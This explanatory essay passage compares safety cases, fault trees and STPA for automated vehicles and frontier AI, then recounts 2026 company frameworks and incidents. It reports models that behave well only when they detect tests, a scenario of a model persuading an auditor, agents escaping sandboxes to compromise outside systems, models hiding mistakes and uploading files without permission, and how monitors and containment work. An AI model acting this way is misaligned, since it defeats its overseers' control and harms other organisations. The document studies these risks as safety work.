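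The usual alternative in engineering is a standard such as IEC 61508, which assigns each safety function a safety integrity level and lists the measures that engineers should take at that level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this works badly for machine learning. The lists were written for conventional software, and the standards don't specify how effective a software measure has to be. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, but image classifiers commonly misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 images. Even the lowest of these error rates is at least ten times the allowed failure rate.

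That comparison is a little unfair, because a car captures many images of a pedestrian, and an error in one of them may not matter. But errors in successive images are not independent, as the Tempe crash showed.

Adler and Klaes propose an assurance case instead, because it makes the author write down what the system assumes about its surroundings. For example, an infrared camera that detects workers depends on their body heat showing through their clothes. Once the author has stated this assumption, the factory can make a rule about clothing. An auditor who only checked that the engineers had taken the listed measures might never ask about the assumption.

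### Criticisms of the UN rules

#### Who is able to assess the case?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules expect. The carmakers are probably right about the shortage, though they have an interest in lighter scrutiny. They also point out that the draft does not specify the qualifications of the auditors or independent reviewers, or whether a reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, but the adviser's staff signed it off without reading the reports behind it.

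Mutual recognition makes this more serious. If one authority approves a car, the other countries that apply No. 185 accept it, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least demanding assessor. In September 2026 the UK also listed requirements in No. 185 that have no instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). In November, GRVA, the forum's working party on automated vehicles, submitted a guidance document that should make assessments more consistent (GlobalAutoRegs).

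#### Secrecy

Manufacturers worry that a safety case will reveal how their systems work to a competitor, through a careless assessor, or to an injured person's lawyers in an American court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants confidentiality agreements for everyone who reads a safety case, and redacted public versions "where appropriate". It also wants internal safety analyses protected from use as admissions in court. This protection could encourage engineers to write frankly, but it would also make it harder for victims to find out what the company knew. Steinzor's objection to confidential offshore safety cases applies more strongly here because everyone who crosses a street shares the risk.

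#### No number

Nobody has defined how well a "competent and careful" driver drives. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA as saying that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The manufacturer must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft sets no minimum number of scenarios. Two assessors could read the same evidence and disagree without either being clearly wrong.

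*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* accepts that a trustworthy safety case needs such reference values but does not settle how to set them. It mentions one approach, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate them.

Other clauses are too strict. Read literally, "shall not cause a collision" requires perfection, while the safety case only has to show that there is no unreasonable risk. The carmakers would prefer to keep only the unreasonable-risk standard. That would make the rules more consistent, but it would also remove one of the few sentences in them that the public can hold a company to.

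The gap could be narrowed without setting one pass mark for every manufacturer. Each manufacturer could choose its own limits, as the pressure-vessel company did, as long as it set them before seeing the results and the assessor could challenge them.

### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but the vote did not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that votes for such a regulation is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it finds it can't. Sidley thought in the spring that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

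The main obstacle to requiring safety cases in the United States is legal. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable, so they cannot easily include a safety case that an official must find convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests putting the safety case in a separate rule on documents and records, with NHTSA auditing compliance once the cars were on sale. That would be easier to staff than approval in advance, but the public would be exposed to the risk before anyone outside the company had read the safety case.

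In July 2026 NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance instead. The proposed chapters cover topics including the SMS, the safety case and monitoring after deployment, and the public may comment until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). Companies must still report certain crashes, and NHTSA has asked to renew that requirement for three years in a reduced form. States still make their own rules about who may operate on their roads. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would replace much of this with a federal framework.

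China is moving faster towards binding rules. Its industry ministry says it is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global text and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Chinese manufacturers may therefore face more fixed requirements, which the UN rules mostly avoid.

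The United Kingdom is a party to the 1958 treaty and also has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), published in June, includes draft principles and a section on the UN regulation. Ministers planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

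Each authorised vehicle will have one company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The act also makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. An employee who prepares a video for a meeting with the regulator will have a strong reason to make sure someone describes what it shows.

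## Proposals for frontier AI: what researchers would combine, and how

Unlike a driverless car, which has one job and a defined set of roads, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day) can be used for many jobs in many settings. The same model may write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions and run experiments for the company that trained it. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to combine the older safety tools for these models. They mostly agree on which tools to borrow, but not on which should come first or how much the result can prove.

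### Why the tools need adapting

A fault tree ends in component failures for which data exist, but frontier AI has had few accidents to supply such data. Developers can measure a model's capabilities, such as how many hacking tasks it completes, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that these scores are only inputs to a risk calculation. The scores don't show who might misuse the model, which targets those people would choose or how much they would succeed in doing.

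Hazards are also harder to find in an AI model by studying its design. An engineer decides what a relief valve will do before drawing it, whereas an AI developer runs a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, and learns afterwards what the model can do. Even then, the developer may miss some dangers. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of models that can take in very long documents. A risk analysis limited to what such a model learned in training would miss the dangerous things it could do with information a user supplies.

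Testing has a problem of its own. A valve can't tell whether it is on a test bench, but a capable enough model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is deceptive in this way. An honest model always passes the company's test. A deceptive one recognises the test, and so passes, nine times out of ten. After a pass, the probability that the model is deceptive is

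$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.091.$$

The test lowered the company's estimate from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. For the relief valve in the first section, 3,000 successful tests were enough to support the claim. But repeating this test 3,000 times would add no further evidence if the model either always recognises this kind of test or never does.

### Pairing each danger with a safeguard

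Campos and colleagues propose a risk management process with four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Most of the six researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and five of the six also wrote the paper on risk modelling, so the two papers are not independent.

To identify risks, the company reads the literature and hires red teams, people who probe a model for weaknesses, to look for dangers that nobody has listed. It then writes scenarios that describe, step by step, how the model could lead to harm. To analyse these risks, it sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed, and translates this into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for example by how many times a month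 users get round them.

The indicators come in pairs. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, triggers a requirement for a certain level of protection against theft. This is meant to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent a year.

The arithmetic behind such a pair might look like this, with invented figures. If criminals who stole the model would have a 10 per cent chance of causing that much damage, the company can tolerate a yearly probability of theft of at most

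$$\frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.10.$$

If the next model raises the criminals' chance to 50 per cent, the probability of theft must fall to 2 per cent. Once two of the tolerance, the danger and the strength of the safeguard are set, the third follows. In practice, few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so Campos and colleagues expect companies to control risk mainly by limiting capabilities. A company that cannot meet the control threshold must pause development until it can.

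The 10 per cent figure is hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues would get such figures from a Delphi survey, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's reasoning and revise their answers. The AI company might ask them which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real damage in this way is still difficult.

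Treatment covers security against theft, limits on what users can do, and what the paper calls assurance processes, which would provide positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. According to the paper, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process with strong guarantees for large language models by early 2025.

Governance covers many of the functions of a safety management system. Each risk has a senior manager as its owner. A chief risk officer, who owns no risks, challenges those managers. A board committee oversees them all, and internal auditors report to the board. A risk register, much like a hazard log, records the owner, indicators, thresholds and residual risk for each entry.

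Most of this work should happen before the final training run. Safeguards such as secure storage take a long time to build, and there is less pressure to compromise when the release date is far away. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, so developers can use them to predict which thresholds the model is likely to cross. They must still measure its performance during training, because the predictions can be wrong.

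### A safety case that can expire

A company could follow such a process carefully and still have thresholds in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that the safety case for each model should justify the company-wide policy as well as show that the company followed it. If the policy requires no extra protection for models below a certain score, whoever writes the safety case must explain why a model with that score is safe enough.

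The safety case can also make the policy more flexible. The policy can require sufficient safeguards without naming them years in advance, and the developer can then argue in the safety case that the chosen ones are sufficient.

Their sketch of a safety case for a model of the time relies on an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The argument includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompts and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements have used up the margin, the company must write a new safety case.

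An expiry rule works only if somebody measures the improvements. Cârlan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies use dynamic safety cases, in which software checks the claims against live indicators. They borrowed the idea from work on driverless vehicle safety, including the safety performance indicators in UL 4600.

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the model's filters stop 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Testers make 500 new attempts each month, so about five should succeed. One month, 12 succeed. If the claim were true, the chance of 12 or more successes would be about half a per cent, so the system marks the claim, and every conclusion that relies on it, as unsupported. Someone must then fix the filters or restrict the model.

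This can catch a filter that stops working. It helps less with a model that conceals its behaviour, because the company has no reliable count of the deceptions it failed to detect. A monthly test may also be too slow if attackers share a new method the day they find it.

### From the hospital ward to the training data

The proposals above concentrate on the model and the company that makes it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that safety also depends on where people use it. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other aims, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects the technical evidence to the people affected, and a grounded one uses established safety practices, such as deriving requirements from hazards. The safety case consists of linked modules:

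- The ethics argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether the trade-offs are justified.
- The system argument covers the setting in which the AI works, including human oversight, backups and monitoring.
- The argument for a model with a specific purpose covers its training data, tests and safety requirements.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the controls on them.

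In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to recommend intensive-care treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm the patient. The model recommended a sudden change in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers changed the training objective to penalise large dose changes and gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, it recommended sudden changes in 8 per cent of cases.

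Here a hazard on the ward led directly to a change in the mathematics of training, the kind of connection the BIG argument is supposed to preserve. This alone does not show that the new model is safe, since 8 per cent is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

A general-purpose model is used in many settings, so its safety analysis can't start from a single one, such as a hospital ward. Habli and colleagues suggest treating the model's dangerous capabilities like a common-cause failure. If one model runs inside a hospital system, a bank and a power company, an ability to hide its behaviour during tests would weaken the safety argument for all three. The developer is best placed to look for such an ability, but each customer must still assess the hazards of its own use.

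This is a sensible division of work, but the general-purpose module is the least developed. Its structure comes from early research that Habli and colleagues say nobody had yet scrutinised independently. The safety case could also become another enormous document. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and a safety case that also covers fairness, privacy and dignity could easily do the same.

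### What STPA found

Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in how people, software and machines control one another. It can find the hazards behind accidents like the Nimrod's, in which probably no part failed.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tried STPA on a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published earlier that year. In the sketch, an AI company uses an untrusted model to help with its research. The model might send the company's secret code to outsiders, so other AI models and human auditors check its work.

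The analysis has four stages:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is stolen intellectual property, and the hazard is that the model sends sensitive data outside the company.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows the commands that each person, team or program can give, and the feedback that comes back.
3. Ask four questions about every command. Could it be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for the wrong length of time?
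4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

One of the commands is an order from the security team to shut the model down. The question about timing leads to a scenario in which the detector works perfectly and alerts the team to an attempted theft, but the team delays the shutdown because the model is in the middle of an important project. Mylius lists several causes for the delay: research goals conflict with security rules, the team thinks closer monitoring will be enough, security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders, and managers underestimate the damage a theft would do.

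In one of the other scenarios, nobody notices a software bug because the safeguard gives no feedback. In another, the model talks an auditor into approving its work. Mylius says the analysis made explicit several causes the safety case would need to address. AI companies say they find hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and he argues that such unstructured methods can easily miss causes like these.

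He does not show that STPA is better than other systematic methods, which he acknowledges might find the same causes. Korbak and colleagues had not intended their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test. Still, the delayed shutdown is a useful finding. The safety case would now need a claim that the security team can stop the model without permission from the research side, and a surprise drill could supply evidence. The company's safety management system would then have to protect that authority when a deadline approached.

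STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so a company with hundreds of scenarios needs risk management to decide which to deal with first. The analysis may not take much staff time, though. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

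### A fault tree without frequencies

Touzet and colleagues want companies to write causal scenarios first and then estimate their probabilities. One of their examples is a fault tree for an AI-driven disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They do not specify exactly how its gates connect, but a sensible version is

$$D = F \text{ AND } U \text{ AND } (T \text{ OR } R).$$

Here $F$ means that AI produces convincing fake media, $U$ that human reviewers fail to detect it, $T$ that targeted messages carry it to persuadable voters, and $R$ that recommendation algorithms spread it. The minimal cut sets are $F, U, T$ and $F, U, R$. Better detection would obstruct both routes, while a ban on targeted messages would leave the route through recommendation algorithms open. A correctly drawn fault tree therefore supports this kind of reasoning without probabilities or other data.

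The calculation survives less well. Suppose experts put $F$ at 50 to 90 per cent for one campaign, $U$ at 20 to 60 per cent, and $T$ OR $R$ at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 per cent, and multiplying the highest gives 27 per cent. But this assumes independence, and reviewers are more likely to miss a fake if it is a good one. Without that assumption, the analyst can say only that

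$$\max\big(0,\; P(F)+P(U)+P(T \text{ OR } R)-2\big) \le P(D) \le \min\big(P(F),\, P(U),\, P(T \text{ OR } R)\big).$$

With the same estimates, $D$ could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. The range is too wide for most decisions, but the upper limit is still useful because the output of an AND gate is never more likely than its least likely input. Strong evidence for one safeguard can therefore limit the total, even if the other estimates are guesses.

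Ignorance can also link events that are otherwise independent. Take two monitors of the same design, and suppose each misses either 1 per cent or 10 per cent of attacks. The company thinks the two rates equally likely and knows that both monitors share whichever is right. The average is 5.5 per cent, and squaring it suggests that both monitors miss 0.30 per cent of attacks. The correct expected value is

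$$\frac{0.01^2 + 0.10^2}{2} \approx 0.0051,$$

or about 0.5 per cent. Touzet and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo simulation for uncertain inputs, in which a computer draws values at random from their possible ranges thousands of times. In this case it would give the right answer only if the analyst drew one shared value for both monitors in each run.

Where events influence each other, they recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. The analyst can then enter a higher chance of missing a fake when the fake is good, and update the estimates with new test results. The starting figures would often come from experts. In a study by Murray that they describe, cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest tasks a model could complete and estimated an attacker's chance of success at one step with the model's help.

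Some parts of fault tree analysis do not transfer to frontier AI at all. A fault tree for a plant can give accidents per year because the analyst knows roughly how often triggering events such as overpressure occur, but attacks have no natural rate. Touzet and colleagues observe that a sender learns from the first 100 failed phishing messages how to write the next one, so the attempts are not repeated trials with a fixed probability. Analysts also cannot yet extend the tree into the model itself, because its internal parts don't have separate functions to test one by one.

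Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe risks "*must* be zero" and that companies should prove this deterministically. They admit that no current method can do so for frontier models, and they call for research into AI whose safety developers can verify. Their comparison with other industries supports a weaker demand than proof of zero risk. Deterministic analysis of a nuclear plant shows only that it would withstand certain severe accidents, and the US Navy's submarine programme asks for "maximum reasonable assurance".

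They also want the risk model to inform the safety case, not be replaced by it. Safety case writers look for enough evidence to support a claim, which is a different task from tracing every route to a disaster. Writers often replace a claim they cannot test, such as "the model cannot help a criminal", with one they can, such as "the model failed these 50 tasks". This leaves out any route to harm that involves a different task.

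Putting numbers on the argument itself would not solve this. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true and the company is 99 per cent confident in each, its confidence that all 20 are true is only $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a risk model with 20 uncertain steps, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge.

### The charge that AI safety cases arrive too late

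Feakins and colleagues criticise more broadly how AI researchers have used safety cases. Most of this work is about whether a finished model is safe to release. The developer tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and argues for deployment. In established safety engineering, the argument begins before development and covers every stage until the system leaves service.

They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but passengers can trust an engine mainly because of the decisions that went into its design and manufacture. An AI developer should likewise explain why it chose its training data, whether its design makes the model's reasoning harder to inspect, and what it will do if a problem appears after release.

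The criticism also applies to one reason AI researchers recommend safety cases, which is that nuclear, aviation and other industries have relied on them. If the AI version leaves out the risk management that those industries practise, their experience no longer supports it. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case papers they list had gone through formal peer review.

Feakins and colleagues note that Clymer and colleagues' influential 2024 paper explicitly concentrates on deployment decisions. Hilton and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, divide the work into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", which makes it harder to see how one stage affects another. They also imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments probably matter more for highly capable systems, because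 a company with a powerful and poorly understood model depends more on its staff noticing trouble and acting on it.

The criticism applies more to some of the work than to the rest. Buhl and colleagues mention that companies in some industries write a safety case before development and keep updating it. Campos and colleagues put most of their process before the final training run.

The comparison with engines is also limited because the effects of design decisions are harder to predict for AI. An engineer can use physics to predict how a thicker blade will behave, but an AI developer can remove dangerous documents from the training data and still not know what the model will be able to do. A record of careful decisions is worth having, but it supports a weaker conclusion for AI than for an engine, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Those tests are weaker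 evidence if the model can recognise them.

### Two hazards, followed through the model's life

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a Goal Structuring Notation diagram. The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it, the diagram shows two of the many events that could make that goal false. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

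For each event, the argument divides into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Each goal needs its own evidence. The diagram draws on published research into filtering training data, automated audits of a model's behaviour, and classifiers that block attempts to bypass the model's rules.

The paper follows the weapons hazard in more detail:

1. The model may have learned dangerous information from its training data. The developer cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data to check.
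2. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left. Training on ratings can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, so the owner must consider that side effect too.

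This leaves a record of what the developer tried at each stage and who accepted the result. The proposal is still only an outline, because the evidence in the diagram comes from other people's research, not from tests of one actual model, and the steps include no estimate of how much risk each measure removes.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from more than 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues cite this result and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those rates come from tests, so a developer would first have to show that the model behaves the same way when it detects no signs of testing.

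Extinction poses another problem. Feakins and colleagues note that its severity could appear infinite, in which case even a tiny probability would produce an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP can help because it lets a risk owner stop before the risk reaches zero, but ALARP can't give an answer until someone sets a finite value on the harm or a limit on its probability. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no safety measure could cost too much.

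### Would honest risk reports be better?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Mylius adds that Greenblatt doubts companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, because they are unlikely to achieve good enough security or rule out scheming.

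Those two points reinforce each other. If a company cannot honestly show that its model is safe, employees whose job is to write a safety case have a strong reason to lower their standards. Employees who write a risk report can do their job even if they conclude that the danger is considerable.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already consists largely of evidence about risk, which the developer gathers throughout development. They agree with Greenblatt about what is wrong with the AI version, and they propose to fix it by adopting the established method in full.

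That addresses the complaint about evidence better than the complaint about motives. The Nimrod programme had all the established tools, yet the people who wrote its safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company could reduce the pressure to conclude that a system is safe by having one team publish its estimate of the risk before another team begins the safety case. The first team would need permission to report that no honest safety case is possible.

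## Frontier AI in practice: company rules, laws and OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

By 2026 the companies that train the most capable AI models had duties that resemble risk management, assurance cases and safety management systems (SMSs). In September 2026 OpenAI went further and said it wanted a safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Its agents, AI models that act through software tools, had already broken into another company's systems.

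### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gives developers one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with severe harm.

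| Part of the chapter | What the company does | Closest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Writes a company-wide policy, including its criteria for accepting a risk | SMS policy |
| Risk identification, analysis and acceptance | Lists severe risks, estimates them and compares them with its criteria | Risk management |
| Model report | Justifies its decision that one model's risks are acceptable | Safety case |
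| Allocation of responsibility | Decides who oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk | SMS |
| Serious incident reporting | Tracks incidents and reports them to the authorities by fixed deadlines | SMS |

In the model report, the company must explain its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and a serious incident or near miss can be such a reason. The fictional pressure-vessel company had a similar rule.

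The Code is weaker than the offshore regimes in one respect. The company sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but can release the model without the office accepting the report. The company also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

OpenAI (2026) published its version of the policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It sets three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation. In the top cyber tier, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

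OpenAI treats a model's test score as a lower bound on its ability, because better prompts or tools may later bring out more. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. When it judges the residual risk acceptable, it documents its reasons and when they may no longer hold.

But unlike Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the framework sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of three of the four risks, so it presumably has figures it could compare with a limit. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much risk counts as "acceptable".

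The section on incidents also contains no instruction to reopen the justification for the model's risk. Staff must find the root cause and work on longer-term solutions, and they "may" hold a retrospective. Elsewhere OpenAI lists incident investigations among the possible sources for a risk assessment, "if applicable", so somebody has to decide whether they apply.

### California, Illinois and Anthropic

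California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It requires a company to describe its safety arrangements truthfully, but not to show that they are good enough.

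Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, listed both states' laws among those the company had supported. He conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. An auditor can then easily end up checking only whether a company followed its rules, not whether the rules are adequate. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the auditors of military safety cases.

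Anthropic's safety policy now relies on Risk Reports. The pilot report, published in 2025, examined whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work or its customers' systems. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. The pilot report is close to the risk reports that Greenblatt proposed. It is also an assurance argument in most respects, since it contains claims and evidence that an outsider can challenge.

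### July and August: an escape and a pause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigned responsibility for severe risks well before the company's training pauses of 2026. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, but only a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

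In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other organisations. The break-in happened before any release, when OpenAI's rules required less. This strongly supports Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases come too late.

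Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the problem began two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their environment. If so, OpenAI missed a warning, as the Nimrod's managers did when a duct ruptured on XV227. The group also questions whether the board's committee, which supposedly has the power to halt a release, uses it.

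After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its systems more strongly, extend monitoring and tighten its thresholds for alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). It held back some larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for them, and restarted one large run on 28 August.

A second concern arose in the same month. OpenAI had determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. The risk assessment led directly to restrictions on development, which is how the Preparedness Framework was meant to work. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which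 dated from 2023.

Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. This was a bold claim, because the company had already found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal.

It is less clear who was responsible for overall risk at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team, and told TNW that the leaders for each type of risk all report to its head of safety (TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)). Either arrangement could work, but someone has to be responsible for cases that combine two types of risk, such as an agent that hides its intentions and uses hacking skills to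 escape.

### September: disclosure and a second escape

According to Lehane, by early September OpenAI was monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and had made an alignment test compulsory before wider internal use of the model. On 16 September it added a framework for disclosing misbehaviour, under which researchers report incidents to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

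OpenAI published six reports with the framework. They describe some models that hid mistakes from users and others that uploaded files to the internet without permission. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. In one, its agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

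That explanation shows how much depends on how behaviour is classified. A repeat of known behaviour is new evidence in a safety case, because a claim that the behaviour is rare, or that a fix has worked, depends on how often it recurs. For example, a second small gas leak from the same joint on an offshore platform would matter more than the first.

On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It had restarted the large run under stricter requirements only 23 days earlier. The second escape did far less damage than the first, but it showed that another claim about containment was wrong.

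### The guidelines for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI set out what a safety case for a training run should contain. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

The technical part covers three subjects, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

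- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises that it is in a test, with thresholds that can block a run. Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing.
- **Containment.** Staff attack the sandbox and the systems around it to find gaps, using versions of the model from the run itself. They store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
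- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misbehaviour and alerts a person on call.

The operating rules, which the journalist 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, are closer to an SMS. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately and sets out both in a written dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. If staff find a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, they must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

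OpenAI also wants the senior leaders in charge of a run to answer in their performance appraisals for the safety case and any incidents (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). After a serious incident, researchers repeat parts of the training with changes to find out what caused the misbehaviour. The company then publishes the findings and a postmortem. Staff must also be able to trace where else they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade another model's work. This rule addresses a common cause of failure, since one misaligned model could affect several later ones.

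#### Three vetoes and one document

Three people with vetoes may protect less than they appear to, because all three read the same safety case. Suppose each would miss a serious flaw one time in five. If they missed flaws independently, all three would miss one with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or one time in 125. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from something the document leaves out. By the beta-factor model from the pressure-vessel example, the probability becomes

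$$0.5 \times 0.2 + (0.5 \times 0.2)^3 = 0.101,$$

or about one time in ten. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same document would hardly change this. The dissent could, because its author goes looking for what the safety case omits. That only works if the author has access to the evidence and does not depend on the training team for promotion.

#### Too many alerts

The monitoring rule is difficult in practice because OpenAI wants a system with high recall, meaning one that misses very little, and such systems raise many false alarms. Suppose agents produce a million records a day and ten contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that flags 99 per cent of those ten and 0.1 per cent of the harmless records will raise about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones. A person who finds nothing wrong in 99 alerts out of 100 will tend to stop reading them carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching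 the road.

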